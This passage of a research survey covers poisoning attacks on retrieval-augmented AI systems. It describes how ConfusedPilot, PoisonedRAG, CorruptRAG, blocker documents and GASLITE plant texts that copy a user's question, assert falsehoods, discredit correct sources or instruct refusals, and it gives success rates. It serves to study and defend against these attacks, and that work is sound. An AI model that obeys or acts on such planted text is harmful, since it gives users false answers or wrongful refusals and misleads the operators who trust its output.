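| Copilot refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |

These delays are much shorter than a day, although Microsoft's documentation says that new shared files are indexed daily. The paper and the documentation may describe different versions of the product. Restricting what the attacker could read slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. With five malicious files and 500 genuine ones, the first effect appeared after 336 seconds when the attacker could open all the genuine files and after 587 seconds when the attacker could open half of them. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't explain the difference.

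### What remained after deletion

Copilot kept using the false report for about 42 seconds after it was deleted. When the researchers kept the file and removed only the false text, that text continued to appear in answers for about 74 seconds. In a similar test with genuine documents, which represented confidential files shared by mistake, the deleted information remained available for about three minutes. Answers based on a deleted file still included a link, but the link no longer worked.

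An attacker would have little time to exploit these gaps, but a copy made by somebody else could last much longer. If Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document, the false sales figures enter the database again under Bob's name, and Eve can delete her own file. Anyone who later checks the author will find an honest employee. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain, but they report testing only one combination, which is planting the overriding report and then deleting it.

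Bob couldn't identify Eve from a dead link or an answer with no citation, but the company's administrators might be able to identify her from SharePoint's records of who created and deleted files.

### How far the ConfusedPilot results go

The experiments show that these failures were possible in one product in 2024. RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't report success rates or how many times they tried each attack. The answers they print also look edited. Copilot reports falling sales, as in Eve's report, but gives the dollar amounts from Alice's. Copilot may have blended the two reports, or the researchers may have written the answers as illustrations.

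SPARK Lab, a university group, says on its page about the research, *ConfusedPilot*, that the problem also occurs in RAG systems that use Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. Mandy (2024), in a piece also titled *ConfusedPilot*, claims that it affects all major RAG implementations. The research paper reports measurements only for Copilot. Mandy was writing for Symmetry Systems, which sells the kind of data-security software it recommends and whose chief executive supervised the research. Mandy also reports that Microsoft contacted the team after it presented the work at the DEF CON security conference.

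SPARK Lab mainly blames companies that set up access control and data security badly. That doesn't fit the sales example very well, since companies normally want sales staff to share reports with executives. The lab itself warns that perfectly separating a company's data is very hard.

### Stolen and shared accounts

An outsider who steals an employee's password can do whatever Eve can, and the company's records will attribute the outsider's actions to that employee. According to Mandy, an attacker only needs an account that can save files where the assistant searches, and this includes outside partners' accounts.

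Some systems give ordinary users more write access than their operators may expect. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examined a database of about 42 million entries that records how the parts of a large body of software depend on each other. Programmers' AI agents query it to answer questions about the code. The agents' tools connected through a shared session that didn't apply separate permissions to each user, so anyone who could log in to read the database could also change it. A shared session may also prevent the database from recording which user made a change.

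The same study points out that programs on a user's machine may inherit its saved login credentials. An attacker who gets a program to run there may not need the password, which leaves little difference between an insider and an outsider.

### When an operator can assume a curated database

Some defences assume that attackers can't write to the database. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) describes a RAG system for a company whose documents are trustworthy but whose users may be hostile. One component copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. A language model then turns these passages into an answer without seeing the user's question, so a hostile user can't give that model instructions directly.

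The design depends on the documents being safe. If one contained planted instructions, the first component could copy them to the model that writes the answer, because they would match a document exactly. Cherubin and Paverd exclude poisoned databases and assume that the owner has inspected every document. The documents don't have to be secret, since the attacker is allowed to read the whole database.

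They call the assumption realistic because the owner fully controls the database and can filter it. It is reasonable for their example, a chatbot that answers from official FAQs and policy documents. Such a collection is usually small and changes slowly, and an employee can approve each new version before the system indexes it. Velmarsh could do the same with its repair manuals.

Owning the database doesn't make it safe, though. Velmarsh fully controls its support mailbox and logs, but the assistant can search a new message or log entry before anyone has read it. The same is true of the nightly copies of webpages, chat messages and customer records.

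Operators also can't rely on a source's good reputation instead of inspecting its documents. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) points out that even PubMed, a widely used database of medical research, has contained fraudulent publications. A team that loads millions of abstracts just because PubMed lists them may therefore load fraudulent research too.

Careful curation limits what a database covers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 expert-written, editorially approved articles and once using its own web searches. Experts reviewed 187 of the web answers and found that 65 (35%) cited at least one source they objected to, nearly always because it was untrustworthy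 or irrelevant. They objected to the curated articles far less often, and only because the articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, were out of date.

The web search version answered more of the questions, while the curated version declined to answer when its articles didn't cover the subject. Software wrote the questions, so real users might run into those gaps more or less often. The study also involved no attacker, so the 35% measures the ordinary unreliability of web sources. An attacker would make the web version less reliable, but could write to the curated one only by getting an article past its editors.

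### Databases that mix internal and external feeds

Many companies use software that puts internal and external text in one index. Microsoft, for example, offers more than 100 ready-made connectors, including ones for the customer-support service Zendesk and for MediaWiki, the software that Wikipedia runs on. The content they copy is stored with a company's own files in what Microsoft calls a unified index.

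In a mixed index, text from the source that is easiest to write to can end up in the model's context with text from the most confidential source. Velmarsh copies forum pages, staff chat and customer records into its nightly index. If an employee asks what the company pays for batteries, the system could retrieve a forum post about battery prices and a chat message containing the confidential price. Instructions planted in the post would reach the model alongside that price, even though the forum member who wrote them had never contacted Velmarsh.

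A connector's name doesn't always show whether outsiders can write the text it indexes. Microsoft describes its enterprise websites connector as a way to index company-owned sites, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Enterprise Website Microsoft 365 Copilot Connector* (2025) presents it as a way to bring external information into Copilot's results. Even a company-owned site may carry text from outsiders, such as product reviews in an online shop. Microsoft's WordPress.com connector copies posts and pages but not comments. Microsoft lists this omission as a limitation, but it keeps out much of what visitors write.

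Some developers keep the sources separate. For example, the admissions assistant described in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) searches community posts only after official pages and FAQs. Asking the model to prefer trusted sources may achieve much less. When Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted websites in the prompt for web searches, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. Their model could choose its own searches, whereas a model that answers from a mixed index can only choose among the k top-ranked texts.

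## Why can one document be enough?

A RAG system gives its language model only a few retrieved texts to answer from, often about five. Someone who gets one text into those five has written a fifth of that material, even if the database holds millions of documents.

### The two conditions

An attack with a planted document succeeds only if the system retrieves the document and the document then changes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

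Let p be the planted document, D the database without it, and R(Q, D) the k texts in D with the highest similarity scores for the query Q. The retrieval condition is

p ∈ R(Q, D ∪ {p})

In words, fewer than k clean texts (those the attacker didn't write) score higher than p.

Let M be the language model and W the set of outputs the attacker would be satisfied with, such as one particular false answer, or any refusal. The generation condition is

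M(Q, R(Q, D ∪ {p})) ∈ W

An attacker who can't see D can't check this in advance, because they don't know what else the model will read next to p. Zou and colleagues used a simpler test, which checks whether the model gives the wanted answer when p is the only text it receives. A document that passes this test can still fail when the model reads it together with four accurate ones.

Leaving aside cases where the system would have given the wanted output anyway, the chance of success is a product:

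P(success) = P(p is retrieved) × P(output is in W, given that p is retrieved)

An operator can therefore stop an attack by making either factor small.

### An example with a million documents

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Velmarsh's index holds one million clean chunks and the system retrieves five. Priya asks whether customers can charge a battery below freezing. The five best clean chunks have similarity scores between 0.64 and 0.74. Someone then plants a forum post that opens with nearly the same question and wrongly answers yes, and it scores 0.88.

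| Rank | No planted post | One planted post | Five planted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | **0.88 (planted)** | **0.88 (planted)** |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | **0.87 (planted)** |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.71 | **0.85 (planted)** |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.69 | **0.84 (planted)** |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.66 | **0.82 (planted)** |
| Planted share of the database | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| Planted share of the retrieved texts | 0% | 20% | 100% |

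The single post makes up about one millionth of the database but one fifth of what the model reads. It also pushes out the chunk that scored 0.64, which might have contained the correct temperature limit.

The post scored higher than it needed to, since any score above 0.64 would have put it in the top five. The size of the database made no difference either, because only documents on the same subject could score high enough to push the planted post out of the top five. If Velmarsh added another million chunks about saddles and invoices, none of them would score above 0.64 for this question.

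With five planted posts, the model receives no clean text. The usual instruction to answer only from the retrieved documents then helps the attacker, because it discourages the model from using what it learned about lithium batteries in training.

### Why a text that repeats the question ranks highly

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses can still get a text retrieved by copying the expected question into it. This works because nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. Genuine documents rarely contain the question, because their writers were explaining a subject without one reader's query in mind.

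Xian and colleagues measured this difference in their study of medical databases. They first looked at what happens to an embedding when someone appends other text T to a question Q. For the embedding models they examined, the result was roughly

E(Q + T) ≈ E(Q) + v

where v is nearly perpendicular to E(Q). The dot product of perpendicular vectors is zero, so

E(Q) · E(Q + T) ≈ E(Q) · E(Q)

The planted text therefore scores about as well as an exact copy of the question, almost regardless of what T contains. With Contriever, a general-purpose embedding model, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and appending text changed it by an average of at most 0.13. With MedCPT, a model trained on medical text, the figures were 88.8 and 1.64.

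Clean documents scored much lower. Xian and colleagues took the five best matches for each question from a collection of medical textbooks. With Contriever, these documents scored only 15% to 28% as high as the question scored against itself, and with MedCPT they scored 45% to 69% as high. An attacker's document that copies the question can therefore score well below the question itself and still outrank the clean documents.

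Some systems rank by cosine similarity instead of the dot product. Adding v makes the planted text's vector longer, so its cosine similarity to the question falls. If v is as long as E(Q), the similarity drops from 1 to about 0.71. The clean documents in the Contriever test had a cosine similarity of only about 0.34 to their questions (an angle of about 70 degrees), so the planted text would still rank above them. Zou and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well with either measure.

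Xian and colleagues then tested retrieval with 225 combinations of three medical collections, three embedding models, five sets of questions and five kinds of appended text. The appended texts included invented patient details, invented diagnoses, and general trivia unrelated to medicine. They counted a planted document as successful if it was one of the top two results for its question.

Success ranged from 58% to 100%. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was at least 95% in every combination. The lowest rates, 58% to 64%, occurred when the system used Contriever on BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions. The kind of appended text made little difference, as the approximation above predicts.

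The size of the collection also made little difference to success rates, which were similar in the smallest (about 126,000 documents) and the largest. In a smaller test on Australian legal questions, the rates were between 78% and 92%.

This study measured only the retrieval condition. It didn't give the documents to a language model, so the results don't show how many answers would have changed. In another test, GPT-4 generated 100 questions that doctors might ask, and the attack succeeded for about 92% of them. That shows the method works on new questions, but not that real doctors would ask them.

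Planted documents that meet both conditions tend to have a recognisable vocabulary. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants a system to name syphilis as the disease that HIV causes. The planted passage is short and needs both words from the question, so that it is retrieved, and words about syphilis, so that it changes the answer. A genuine article on HIV covers more ground and repeats those words less densely, and some filters use this difference to detect planted text.

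### PoisonedRAG and the five planted texts

Zou and colleagues designed an attack that makes a RAG system give the attacker's chosen false answer to a chosen question. Each planted text has two parts, one to meet each of the two conditions.

The attacker writes the second part first. They give a language model the question and the false answer, and ask for a passage of about 30 words that supports the answer. In one example, the question was who runs OpenAI and the false answer was Tim Cook, and GPT-4 wrote a few sentences reporting that Cook had left Apple to take the job. The attacker then checks whether a model gives the false answer when this passage is its only context, and generates another passage if it doesn't. On average, it took fewer than three attempts to get a passage that worked.

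The first part gets the text retrieved. Zou and colleagues tested two settings that differ in what the attacker knows:

- **Black-box:** The attacker can't inspect or query the embedding model, so they simply copy the question in front of the passage.
- **White-box:** The attacker has the embedding model's parameters, for example because the operator uses a public model. Software then changes individual words in the copied question until the whole text is as similar as possible to the original question.

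In both settings, the attacker can't see the other documents or query the language model that writes the answers, so they have less access than the attacker in the jamming study.

The experiments used three public collections. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million texts and HotpotQA about 5.2 million, both taken from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has about 8.8 million texts from webpages. From each, Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. For each question, they planted five texts and the system retrieved five.

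In the black-box setting with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded for 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Of the 48 results across eight models, three collections and both settings, 43 were 90% or higher, four were 88% or 89%, and one was 74%. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures don't predict how a current model would behave.

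Knowing the embedding model helped surprisingly little. The white-box attack, which used this knowledge, got slightly more texts retrieved but sometimes produced fewer false answers. Zou and colleagues suspect that its word changes damaged the meaning of some texts.

They also planted incomplete versions of the text, which show how much each condition matters. The table gives results for PaLM 2.

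| What the attacker planted, five copies or variants | Planted texts retrieved, Natural Questions | False answers, Natural Questions | False answers, HotpotQA | False answers, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false passage only | 48% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% | 99% | 91% |

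The question alone was always retrieved on Natural Questions but almost never produced the false answer, because it gave the model no false claim to repeat. The false passage produced many false answers even without the copied question. So an ordinary page that states a falsehood about the right subject can do much of the same damage, even if its writer knows nothing about retrieval.

The planted texts had almost no effect on other questions. The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks a sample of ordinary questions would probably not find the attack.

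Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger database, made from the same December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used. When they planted five texts per question among 21 million, the system still gave the false answer to 94% to 100% of the questions in the black-box setting. This agrees with the invented example, where the number of unrelated documents made no difference.

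The attack was weaker against an agent that chooses its own searches, succeeding for 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions from the three collections. The agent breaks a question into several searches with its own wording, which probably gives clean texts more chances to be retrieved.

The reported success rates may overstate the attack's effect for two reasons. First, the software counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response rejected it. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions results for five models by hand, most rates were lower, by up to 8 percentage points. Second, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly without any attack, so some of the false answers replaced answers that were already wrong.

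The larger limitation is that five planted texts can fill all five places, so the main results mostly show what a model does when nearly everything it reads is false. When the system retrieved 50 texts from HotpotQA, about 10% of them planted, the success rate fell to 41%. That is less than half of the original figure, but still high for such a small share of the text.

### CorruptRAG and the single planted text

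In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. They argue that planting five texts takes more work and is easier to detect. The single text has to change the answer even though the model also reads four clean ones.

Those four texts counter the planted one less than their number suggests, because they often don't contain the correct answer. For 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check how many of the top five clean texts contained the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did, and the rest were on related subjects. In the Velmarsh example, the chunks that scored 0.71 and 0.69 might cover storing batteries in winter but not charging them.

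The CorruptRAG attack starts with a copy of the question, as in PoisonedRAG. The rest of the text states the correct answer, calls it an outdated error found in many sources, and claims that newer information confirms the false answer. This supplies an apparent reason to disregard the accurate documents, even if several of them agree. In a second version, a language model rewrites this into a more natural passage, which is also meant to affect answers to related questions.

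Both versions contain false statements about the world and about other documents, and no instructions to the model. ConfusedPilot used a similar method against Copilot. A false sales report determined Copilot's answer once the report included a claim that it overrode all other documents.

The table shows the share of Natural Questions for which each attack produced the false answer, with one planted text and five retrieved.

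| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

Across all three collections, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions, compared with 48% to 83% for PoisonedRAG with one text. The models tested all came out before 2025, so these rates also describe older models.

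The weaker attack used a single text that stated a falsehood and made no claims about other sources. It still beat four clean texts about half the time or more, which is often enough to matter to an operator.

The system retrieved CorruptRAG's text for 98% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. With GPT-4o, the first version of the attack succeeded on 89% of the questions, so by the product formula it changed the answer in about 0.89 / 0.98, or 91%, of the cases where the system retrieved the text. In most of the failures, the system retrieved the text but GPT-4o did not give the attacker's answer.

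Retrieving more clean text didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30, which reduced the planted text to about 3% of what the model read, and reported similar attack success rates. PoisonedRAG became less effective as its share of the text fell, but CorruptRAG seems to depend less on its share because it discredits the other texts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of language models to trust recent information. Their evidence is indirect. They removed the words "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" one at a time, and the attack still worked each time. The attack may work less because the text claims to be recent than because it mentions the correct answer and rejects it.

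CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues say this is easy, since the attacker can ask the system first. That is true of a public chatbot but not of an assistant like Velmarsh's, which strangers can't query. But a stranger could often find the answer elsewhere. Velmarsh's temperature limits, for example, are probably in the manual that comes with every bicycle. An exception is the price Velmarsh pays for batteries, which only staff and suppliers know.

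### Making the system decline to answer

An attacker may want to suppress a true answer without replacing it. Suppose the courier firm that shares a chat channel with Velmarsh has been damaging bicycles. One of its employees might want the assistant to stop answering questions about damaged deliveries. The employee would only need to plant a message that makes the assistant reply "I don't know".

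In their study of jamming, Shafran and colleagues call the planted text a blocker document. Their attacker can query the system and revise the blocker, but doesn't know which models the system uses. Every blocker begins with the exact question the attacker wants to suppress, followed by text that one of three methods produces:

- **Instruction:** The text tells the model to ignore the other documents and give a particular refusal.
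- **Text from another language model:** GPT-4 Turbo writes a short passage that makes the question seem unanswerable.
- **Trial and error:** Software revises the text token by token, guided by the system's responses.

The trial-and-error method needs neither an instruction nor another language model. It usually stopped well before the limit of 1,000 rounds, but the average of 160 rounds still took about 5,000 queries for one blocker. It produces a string of unrelated words that a person would notice at once and some filters can detect.

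A blocker made with the second method can work without containing any instruction. For a question about the state where a film was shot, GPT-4 wrote in its blocker that the location was unclear and that nobody could answer accurately without more data. The system then declined to answer, although it had previously answered from the other retrieved documents. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, asked to write a blocker for the same question, produced an ordinary description of the film, and the system answered as usual. Using Claude instead of GPT-4 to write the blockers halved the success rate on average.

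The system retrieved the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time. The blocker was the top result in 82% of cases on Natural Questions and 50% on MS-MARCO. The system never retrieved a blocker for any other question tested.

Shafran and colleagues counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not after it. The table gives the share of questions jammed when the system used Contriever and the attacker wanted it to claim that it lacked information. The first figure in each cell is for Natural Questions and the second for MS-MARCO.

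| Model | Instruction | Text from GPT-4 Turbo | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% / 75% | 47% / 42% | 61% / 65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87% / 79% | 47% / 49% | 60% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% / 56% | 53% / 32% | 67% / 53% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% / 68% | 28% / 27% | 45% / 52% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86% / 71% | 20% / 21% | 50% / 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% / 68% | 29% / 25% | 34% / 38% |

These are small open models from 2023 and 2024. Instructions, the simplest method, did best here but were less reliable when the attacker wanted a different kind of refusal. On Natural Questions with Mistral, they succeeded for 82% of questions when the refusal cited a lack of information, 21% when it cited harmful content and 23% when it cited false or misleading information. Trial and error varied less, succeeding for 34%, 45% and 35% respectively.

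A blocker also takes the place of one clean document, and losing that document might by itself leave the system unable to answer. Shafran and colleagues tested this by retrieving four clean documents and no blocker. The system then failed on 10% of the questions with Llama 2 7B, 5% with Mistral and none with Vicuna 7B. These rates are far below those for the blockers, so most of the effect came from what the blockers contained.

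Adding more blockers weakened the attack. In a smaller test with Llama 2 7B, one blocker jammed 66% of the questions and three jammed 46%. The software had produced each blocker separately, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that the blockers interfered with each other. False passages that all support the same answer, as in PoisonedRAG, reinforce each other instead.

Blockers made by trial and error rarely worked on a model other than the one they were made for. They succeeded at most 19% of the time when moved between the six models in the table, and at most 13% when moved to eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker who can't query the target system would therefore do better with one of the other two methods. Blockers made directly against three of the commercial models jammed three of ten questions on each of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten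 on GPT-4o.

### Safety scores and jamming

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and Shafran and colleagues suspected that this training makes jamming easier. They compared their results with scores from DecodingTrust, a set of tests for properties such as avoiding offensive language and protecting private data. Llama 2 7B had the best overall score and was the easiest to jam. Vicuna 7B and a version of Mistral 7B scored lower and were harder to jam. Shafran and colleagues conclude that models with higher safety scores are more vulnerable to jamming.

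The comparison covers only three models, and DecodingTrust scored a different version of Mistral from the one attacked. Two other safety benchmarks also ranked Llama 2 7B as the safest, but their rankings of the remaining models didn't match how vulnerable those models were.

The explanation is still plausible, because a model that declines more readily should be easier to push into declining, especially on grounds of harm. In the trial-and-error tests, Llama 2 7B was easier to jam with a refusal about harmful content than with one about missing information in three of four settings. The opposite was true of Mistral in three of four settings. Most of these differences are around 10 percentage points on fewer than 100 questions, so they could be due to chance.

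### Why a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer

A wrongful refusal is harder to detect than a false answer. If the assistant tells Priya that batteries charge safely at minus ten degrees, she can check that with a mechanic or in the manual. A refusal gives her no claim to check, so she would realise that something had gone wrong only if she knew that the database contained the answer.

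Refusals are also common in systems that nobody has attacked. In the jamming study, the systems failed to answer 7% to 51% of questions before anyone planted a blocker, depending on the models and the collection, so one more "I don't know" would be hard to notice. Operators even ask models to admit ignorance rather than guess.

A single refusal harms the user less, since they often look for the answer elsewhere. The harm is greater when they don't look further. For example, if a manager asks for a summary of complaints about the courier and the assistant replies that it has too little information, the manager may conclude that there were few complaints.

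### What each effect requires of the system

Planted documents have four main effects: false answers, refusals, leakage of confidential text to someone who shouldn't have it, and unwanted actions, in which the system issues a command or changes a record.

| Effect | What the model has to do | What the system must have |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Repeat a false claim | Retrieval and a model that answers from the retrieved text |
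| Refusal | Decline a question it could have answered | The same |
| Leakage | Put confidential text into an output that reaches the attacker | Confidential text in the context or within reach of a tool, and a way out, such as a link, an image or a record the attacker can open |
| Unwanted action | Issue a harmful command or request | A tool that can act, with enough permission to do harm and no effective human check |

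The first two effects are possible in every RAG system, even a public chatbot with no secrets and no tools. The operator can make them less likely but can't remove the capability the attacker uses, because the system exists to answer from retrieved text.

Planted text can leak data or cause unwanted actions only with the help of something else that an operator can remove, such as the image that carried data out in EchoLeak or the command tools of the agents that read logs. Without the image or the tools, the same text could still have produced a misleading answer.

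Xian and colleagues use "leakage" differently. In their example, the attacker plants a document containing somebody's personal details, and the system later retrieves it for other users. The attacker already had those details, so the attack spreads private information but doesn't steal it. The attack needs only ordinary retrieval and belongs with false answers in the table.

Planted text can cause an unwanted action without containing an instruction. If a system can act on its answers, as the repair agents in the AIOpsDoom tests could, a false statement may be enough.

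## Do laboratory results hold in deployed systems?

In the main tests of PoisonedRAG and jamming, the attacker knew the exact question, the planted text went into the database in one piece, and the system ranked texts with a single embedding model. Most of the language models were small or are now old. A company's assistant may differ in all these respects. In later tests without some of these advantages, the attacks mostly became less reliable or took more resources, but many still worked often enough to matter to an operator.

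### When the attacker doesn't know the question

A stranger can guess that Velmarsh's staff will ask about batteries, but not how they will phrase the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured how much this uncertainty costs an attacker. Their attack, GASLITE, starts with the message the attacker wants to spread and adds 100 tokens of generated text to raise its ranking. The attacker collects or invents a sample Q of questions on the subject, and software averages their embeddings:

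c = (1/|Q|) · Σ E(q)

It then changes the added tokens a few at a time and keeps the changes that bring the whole passage closer to c. If the questions lie close together, a passage near c is near many of them. An attacker who can plant several passages sorts the questions into the same number of groups and aims one passage at the average of each group.

The attacker needs the embedding model's parameters but doesn't need to see the database or query the system. Many operators use public embedding models. One of the models tested, MiniLM, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025.

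Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine embedding models on MS-MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages also used in the PoisonedRAG tests. They counted a question as a success if a planted passage appeared in the top ten results for it. They tested with questions they hadn't given the software, except where the attacker knew the exact question.

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
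|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 100% with all nine models |
| The subject, and a sample of questions about it | 10 | More than half, on average, with six of the nine models |
| Only a sample of questions on all kinds of subjects | 100 | 5% to 20% with most models |

An attacker who knows only the subject succeeds much less often than one who knows the exact question, but the ten planted passages make up only about a millionth of this collection. The rate is much lower for general questions because they are so scattered that few lie near any one average. If the system retrieved five texts instead of ten, the rates for unseen questions would be lower, but the rate for a known question would stay at 100% because the planted passage always ranked first.

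Copying the question into a passage did much worse than GASLITE. When the attacker knew the exact question, the passage with the copy reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the model. The messages in this test were toxic statements unrelated to the questions, which made retrieval harder than in the medical tests by Xian and colleagues. When the attacker knew only the subject, copying sample questions about it failed with every model except Contriever.

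Contriever was unusually easy to attack. A single GASLITE passage reached the top ten results for every unseen question on the chosen subject. Zou et al. and Shafran et al. both used Contriever, so their retrieval rates may be higher than they would be with another embedding model. But their planted texts were about the question's subject, so switching models would probably reduce their retrieval rates less than it did for the toxic statements.

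Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models using the dot product were generally easier to attack, because a passage can score highly by having a very long vector. Among models using cosine similarity, those that were easier to attack tended to give even unrelated texts high similarity scores. These are correlations across a handful of models, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

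### Many questions with few planted texts

An attacker can target a long list of expected questions with relatively few texts if the same response will do for all of them. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about attackers who want every answer to be a refusal or to include a link to a malicious website. The software sorts questions with similar meanings into groups of similar size, then writes one text for each group. With 100 texts added to a database of millions, the attack succeeded for more than 90% of questions in sets of up to 2,000. At five texts per question, as in the main PoisonedRAG tests, an attacker would need 10,000 texts for 2,000 questions.

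The groups need to be balanced because a text aimed at too many questions is less similar to each one. The attack also requires the embedding model's parameters. The 90% figure applies to questions the attacker chose in advance, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack works on questions the attacker didn't expect.

In *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, Zhao, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) assumed the attacker knew none of the users' questions. The title refers to an answer in which Google's AI search suggested putting non-toxic glue on pizza, after retrieving a prank post from Reddit. Their attack, LIAR, uses documents from a database in place of the unknown questions. When they moved the planted texts to databases that hadn't been used to create them, the systems still retrieved the texts for 70% to 77% of questions, far above the 5% to 20% that Ben-Tov and Sharif found for general questions.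 The embedding model may explain part of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues name Contriever among the public models an attacker could exploit.

Zhao and colleagues needed the planted text to be retrieved and then to make the language model produce harmful content, such as a threat. They developed the text on different models from the ones they attacked. On Natural Questions, it succeeded in 58% of cases with Vicuna 13B, 29% with GPT-3.5, 17% with GPT-4 and 3% with Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models are now at least two years old. Developers train models to refuse to write threats, but this training gives little protection against a false statement about battery care.

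### Whether planted text survives chunking

Chunking can split a planted text or join it to other people's text, which changes its embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on OpenWebUI, a chat application that people can run on their own computers. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten GASLITE passages with a negative description of Harry Potter at random places in the first book. They had made the passages earlier from MS-MARCO's search questions and didn't adapt them to the books or to OpenWebUI's chunking.

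They then asked 20 questions about how the books' characters see Harry. The application retrieved three chunks for each question and passed them to GPT-4o mini. The three chunks included a planted passage for 13 questions (65%), and seven answers (35%) turned negative. When they planted only the description, without the generated text, the application retrieved it for one question and no answer turned negative.

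Chunking often joined a planted passage to ordinary text from the book, and the attack still worked. The planted text changed the answer in about 54% of the cases where the application retrieved it, according to the product formula (0.35 / 0.65). Twenty questions on one subject are too few for a precise rate. The attacker also knew which embedding model the application used by default.

Chunking probably affects each of Velmarsh's feeds differently. A short forum post may share a chunk with other riders' replies, so the chunk's embedding would partly reflect those replies. An email to the support address usually arrives as a separate document, and its sender can write a long email that repeats the message, as Aim Labs did in EchoLeak, so that every chunk contains a complete copy.

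### When the attacker doesn't know how the system works

An attacker can learn what works by trial and error without knowing any of the system's components. Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RIPRAG*, had a small language model write a planted text, added the text to the database, asked the target question, and recorded only whether the system gave the false answer. They used the result to train the small model and then repeated the process. The training reward was

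R = λ · s + (1 − λ) · m

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise, m measures how many keywords the text shares with the question, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The software gives credit for m only if the text also contains the false answer.

The second term, m, matters because early attempts nearly always fail, and the small model can't learn from a long run of zeros. In one set of tests on Natural Questions, removing m cut the success rate from 72% to 9%. Removing s, so that the small model got no feedback on whether an attack had worked, cut it to 48%. Removing s had little effect on HotpotQA, where the rate fell from 82% to 76%, but on MS-MARCO the rate fell from 78% to 20%. An attacker who can't query the system may therefore succeed slightly less often or much less often, depending on the documents and questions.

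Lv and colleagues attacked a system that combined the rankings of two embedding models and then applied a reranker, a slower model that re-examines a first batch of candidates and reorders them. The table gives the share of questions for which one planted text produced the false answer. Each cell gives the figures for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, black-box | RIPRAG |
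|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 29% / 53% / 26% | 94% / 100% / 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32% / 55% / 22% | 76% / 94% / 76% |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 39% / 59% / 41% | 62% / 86% / 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 23% / 39% / 15% | 52% / 55% / 49% |

DeepSeek's model is by far the largest of the four, and RIPRAG still succeeded against it about half the time. One of RIPRAG's texts gave the correct birth years for Arthur Conan Doyle (1859) and the novelist Penelope Lively (1933), but then concluded that Lively was born first.

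PoisonedRAG's success rates in the table are well below the 90% or more that Zou and colleagues usually reported. Lv and colleagues attribute the decline to the more complex retrieval, but their own figures suggest that the main cause is the smaller number of planted texts. In a simpler system with Contriever and the same kind of reranker, planting one text instead of three lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. With one planted text, the success rates in the simple and complex systems differed by at most 7 points, and in some cases the attack succeeded more often in the complex system.

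Guessing the wrong embedding model can make an attack less effective. Lv and colleagues also tried PoisonedRAG texts that software had tuned for the embedding model Contriever. Against the complex system, which didn't use Contriever, these texts did worse than a plain copy of the question in 10 of 12 comparisons.

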